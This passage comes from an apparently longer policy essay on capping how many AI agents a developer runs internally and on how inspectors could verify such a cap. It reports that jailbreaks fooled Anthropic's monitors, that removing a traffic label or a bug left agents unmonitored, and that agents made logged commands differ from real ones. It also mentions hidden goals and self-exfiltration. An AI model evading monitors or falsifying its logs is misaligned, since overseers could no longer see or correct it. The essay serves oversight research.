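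A short breach would matter much less. If 15,000 agents ran for one hour, the extra 6,000 would add about 0.2 alerts, which the reviewers would never notice. The conclusion would still hold even though the first premise was false. The developer could therefore replace that premise with a weaker one, that the average over any week is no more than 9,000 agents. A different safety case might conclude that no more than 9,000 agents could ever join an attack, and a one-minute breach could undermine that conclusion. An inspector would need weekly averages to check the first case and a record of every peak to check the second.

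### When the premise carries the argument

Doubling the number of agents is a quick test of whether a conclusion depends on the cap. In the sample, 18,000 agents would raise up to 90 alerts a week, and the conclusion would fail. But if the conclusion is that nobody can steal the weights, and only 50 agents can reach them, doubling the number of other agents changes very little, because that conclusion depends mainly on permissions.

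Delaney and colleagues' framework of means, motive and opportunity gives similar results. A cap reduces means, because a small group can't do everything a large one can, and it reduces opportunity, because reviewers have fewer agents to watch. It doesn't change motive, because a hidden goal in the weights affects every copy. The developer needs separate evidence on motive, such as tests that record what a model does when it has a tempting chance to misbehave.

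Delaney and colleagues also treat malicious employees as a separate threat, since an internal model can greatly increase the damage one person does. A cap can help limit that damage, a use that safety cases about misaligned agents can overlook. A company-wide limit of 9,000 instances would let one employee use thousands of idle slots at night, but a limit of 20 per person would prevent this unless colleagues lent their accounts.

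| Harm | What mainly prevents it | What a cap adds |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends the weights outside | Access and network restrictions | Very little, unless it covers the agents with access |
| An agent corrupts the next model's training data | Restrictions on the data and checks of it | Less work for the people checking |
| An employee uses agents for a cyberattack | Logs and restrictions on tools | A smaller attack, if the cap applies per person |
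| Many agents overwhelm a security team | Limits on contact and on numbers | A good deal |

Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting how many people have each level of access. Companies could do the same for agents. If a company runs 9,000 agents, a regulator would learn more from hearing that 50 can reach the weights, 2,000 can launch training runs and 6,950 can do neither than from hearing only the total.

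Weak monitoring can make the sample case look stronger than it is. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitors with the company's permission. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that basic jailbreaks (text written to make a model ignore its instructions) reliably fooled the monitors, even after METR warned them about the attack. If agents used such tricks, the developer would see fewer alerts and its reviewers would have time to spare. The developer might even conclude that it could safely raise the cap.

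### What an inspector could check

Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Their main proposals concern monitoring, permissions and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. In an appendix, they suggest that evaluators could also verify "pacing commitments", including limits on inference compute or on the internal use of AI to speed up AI development. The appendix doesn't mention the number of instances, but a concurrency cap would fit the description. They argue that such commitments may be so technically specific that checking them requires access to internal systems and records, and to the staff who implement the commitments.

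An inspector checking a cap has six main things to look at, and each has its own blind spot.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and permit logs | When each agent started and stopped, and which requests the system refused | Agents that never requested a permit |
| Bills and contracts | Leased chips, contractors and use of rivals' models | Agents on the developer's own chips |
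| Accelerator use | Busy chips that no permit accounts for | Agents that are waiting |
| Power use | A whole undeclared cluster | A few thousand extra agents |
| Surprise tests | Whether the system refuses an agent above the limit | Routes the inspector didn't try |
| History of changes | Who raised the limit, when and why | Changes made outside the official system |

#### Matching the count to the hardware

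Suppose the developer declares 9,000 agents. Each agent generates an average of 25 tokens a second, and each accelerator produces 1,000, so the agents should keep about 225 accelerators busy. If the inspector finds 300 busy, the other 75 could be running 3,000 undeclared agents. The difference could also have an innocent explanation, such as longer contexts or agents that spend less time waiting for tools. The inspector would ask for the records of those 75 accelerators to see which sessions they were serving.

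A power meter would probably not have revealed the extra 75 accelerators. If each accelerator and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, those 75 draw about 110 kilowatts, which is less than 0.1% of the 150 megawatts that a site with 100,000 accelerators draws. Power readings are useful for finding a hidden cluster of 20,000 accelerators, which would draw 30 megawatts, but they can't confirm a count of agents.

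None of these hardware checks can detect an agent that has been waiting for days. To find such an agent, the inspector has to search the saved sessions and test whether software can restart them without a person.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes records that would make this matching much easier. Each company would log all its computing in accelerator-hours, along with the user, chip type and time. The entry for a research job would also link to the agent that started the job and any agents the job started in turn, so an inspector could follow a chain of subagents back to the first request. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

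Their proposal is meant to verify how a company divides its compute between uses. In their example, research on making models more capable uses 66% of compute without pacing and 20% with it. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That error hardly matters when checking a fall from 66% to 20%, but it is very large when checking a cap on agents. If the error were 6% of all compute at a site with 100,000 accelerators, it would equal 6,000 accelerators, enough to run 240,000 of the agents in the example above.

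A cap meant to slow research is therefore easier to verify from outside than one meant to limit the number of agents. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify today or in the near future. Checking the number of instances requires access to the software that issues permits, and usually to the staff who run it.

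#### Testing whether the records are true

Logs can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. METR found that Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing one setting removed the label, so the traffic was no longer monitored. METR also found a bug that had left subagents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day. A count of agents that relied on the same label would have missed the unlabeled traffic, and a count with the same bug would have left out subagents, perhaps most of the total.

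The Hugging Face investigation had similar problems. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from the real ones. An inspector should therefore take the count from machines that agents can't alter, and compare at least two counts from different sources.

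A surprise test is more direct. If 8,700 agents are running under a cap of 9,000, the inspector could request 400 more, all harmless. The system should start about 300 and refuse the rest. The inspector should repeat the test in each cluster, with each model, through a contractor's account and from inside an agent trying to start subagents. The inspector should also briefly disconnect the permit database to confirm that new agents don't start unchecked.

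Occasional inspections can easily miss rare breaches. If a developer exceeded its cap on 5% of days, ten random one-day checks would have a 40% chance of including at least one of those days. Reaching 95% would take about 60 checks. Continuous records cover every day, which is one reason to prefer a resident inspector to a visiting one. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessments, because internal systems change too quickly for periodic reviews to stay accurate. They compare this to nuclear power in the United States, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

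Permanent access would also make surprise tests easier. Without it, developers may need time to vet visitors and prepare equipment for them, which gives staff a chance to fix or hide problems before the test.

The history of changes to the cap matters because a developer could obey its cap every day and still make it meaningless by raising it each time it was about to restrict anyone. For example, it might raise the limit from 9,000 to 12,000 in March and to 20,000 in June. The inspector should report the highest limit in force during the period, how often the developer raised the limit, and how many extra instances exemptions allowed.

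Staff can often explain what the records leave out. An inspector could ask researchers what they do when the system refuses them an agent. If several say they use a colleague's account or an outside model, the inspector can check those next.

Outside checks take time and money. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI and needed six, and their AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 of API credits. Checking the number of parallel instances should cost much less than studying agents' reasoning, because it needs mostly start times, stop times and permits. It would still need people who understand the developer's systems, and Charnock and colleagues note that few organizations can do this kind of work.

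### What METR saw and what the public could read

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating is the most extensive recent example of outside access to a developer. According to Infobae, METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed staff, and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic also gave METR a private version of its August risk report for a companion review.

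The access let METR reach conclusions that outsiders without it could not have reached. According to ETV Bharat, METR judged that the public risk report had understated the acceleration under way at the time. Earlier, when reviewing the February risk report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate but, because other evidence had since appeared, agreed that the risk was very low. A developer could make a similar error when summarizing its own agent counts, and an outside reviewer with the underlying records could find it.

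The public saw much less. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

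Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential material that other developers could use to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, added that the material was commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster and increase the risks METR is worried about.

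That is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods. But hiding them also protects a company from its competitors, and readers can't tell how much of the missing material would have been dangerous to publish. METR has some independence from the company because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers give it free access to their models.

A count of agents should be easier to publish. Anthropic has already disclosed that it runs about 30,000, and saying that the number stayed below a limit reveals no research method for rivals to copy. The evidence for that statement is more sensitive, because an inspector who matches agents to accelerators needs to know how many tokens each chip produces and how the company arranges its clusters, and competitors would want the same information. The public would probably see the result of the inspector's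 check but not the figures behind it.

The agreement should therefore list the facts that the developer can't redact: the cap, the highest count, the number and length of any breaches, and every change to the limit. Under the terms of METR's study, Anthropic could have classed a breach as non-public information. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrower right of redaction, which would let a developer protect sensitive information but not hide a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something similar, but his version still lets the company remove commercially sensitive information, which might cover much of what Anthropic removed in November.

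### What developers have promised

No developer appears to have published a numerical cap on its internal instances, even after the attack on Hugging Face. The limits under discussion in the autumn of 2026 mostly concern how capable a model may be. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes growing interest in such limits at an AI conference in October. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor and understand their models better. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that these limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

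OpenAI also wants the law to require developers to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Such a law could require a total count of agents, which OpenAI's reports don't include.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. The evaluators would have ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. McCandlish says the METR study was separate from Anthropic's commitment, so the November redactions don't show how the company will treat its embedded evaluators. Neither company's pledge includes a cap, but both would make one much easier to check.

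There is good reason to doubt that a voluntary cap would last. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A year earlier, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*).

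Despite these two examples, developers do sometimes make sacrifices. OpenAI held back its largest training run for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and it wrote that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But that restraint was temporary and followed clear warning signs. A cap has to hold for years, including long periods when nothing seems wrong, and each new model increases what a developer gives up by keeping it.

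A developer could make its promise more credible by agreeing, for example, to give 30 days' notice and publish an updated safety case before raising the limit. Outsiders could then object before the extra agents started. The developer could still break the promise, but not secretly if evaluators were on site. A cap that the developer can raise overnight and nobody inspects gives the public very little assurance, though it may still help the developer's own reviewers.

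### The cost of acting alone

The main objection to a voluntary cap is competition. Rodriguez argues that each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. The companies might all prefer a slower pace and still refuse to be the first to slow down. A careful developer that capped its agents might also lose its lead to a less careful one, which would make the industry more dangerous.

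The objection is weak against a cap that mostly removes agents waiting for chips or human attention, but much stronger against a cap low enough to slow research.

Applying the same rule to every company removes most of this disadvantage, provided that the rule cuts each company's agents by the same proportion. A flat limit of 10,000 agents would take away two-thirds of the agents at a company running 30,000 and none at one running 8,000. If both had to cut to a third instead, each would slow by the same factor, about 1.7 at $\lambda = 0.5$ under the earlier formula for the parallel penalty, so neither would gain on the other. But a proportional rule rewards a company for running as many agents as possible before the rule takes effect, so the baseline should be the number of agents it ran at an earlier date.

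Companies could agree among themselves to cap parallel instances, each keeping its cap only while the others kept theirs. They would need a shared definition of an instance and inspectors who report on all of them, because a company could otherwise leave its subagents out of its count and appear to comply. The agreement would be fragile, since any company that suspected cheating or fell behind would have a reason to leave.

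A law could impose the same limits without relying on trust between rivals. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research with published results. Only 5% would remain for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive internal access would check the shares, and the same percentages would apply to every leading company. IFP, an American think tank, proposes moving resources away from automated research only after that research crosses a threshold of severe risk, since slower progress would also delay growth and new medicines. Neither proposal caps the number of instances, but the same auditors could check a cap.

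The AI Futures Project also explains why a fixed cap might be the wrong rule. A cap set at a constant share of compute gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but the time would be more valuable later. If regulators could do it well, the project would prefer to limit each company's risk, as estimated by independent assessors. A company with better monitoring and stricter permissions could then run more agents. But assessors could disagree, and a fixed cap, though cruder, is harder to manipulate than their estimates. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

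National law would not bind foreign developers. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to copy and weaker algorithms to steal. This would only partly solve the problem, since Chinese companies also do their own research, and the project would loosen its limits on American companies if China accelerated. A reciprocal or legal cap therefore largely addresses the competition objection for the companies it covers, but only partly for everyone else.

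### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have nearly the same rules on internal use. As Delaney and colleagues explain, a developer of the most powerful models must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using them internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, but both require the developer to follow it.

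Both laws require developers to review their safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Neither law addresses the number of copies more directly than that. An increase from 3,000 agents to 30,000 would plausibly count as extensive use, but neither law specifies a number.

The European Union's rules are less clear. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from their general-purpose models, but doesn't specify whether internal use is covered. The accompanying Code of Practice is more explicit: it covers internal use, treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, and requires protection against models that try to copy themselves out of the company. Developers that sign it must tell the European AI Office how they use a model, including any use to build or test other models. A thorough answer might include the number of instances,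 but the code doesn't require it.

None of these rules requires a developer to count its instances, report the total or keep it below a limit, but they can give a voluntary cap some legal force. If a developer wrote a limit of 9,000 agents into its California framework, it would violate its own published plan by exceeding that limit. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Charnock and colleagues, so an outsider could regularly check a cap written into an Illinois framework.

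The penalties are small, however. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Compute in Anthropic's April experiment cost $22.50 per agent-hour, and at that rate $1 million would pay for 30,000 agents for about an hour and a half.
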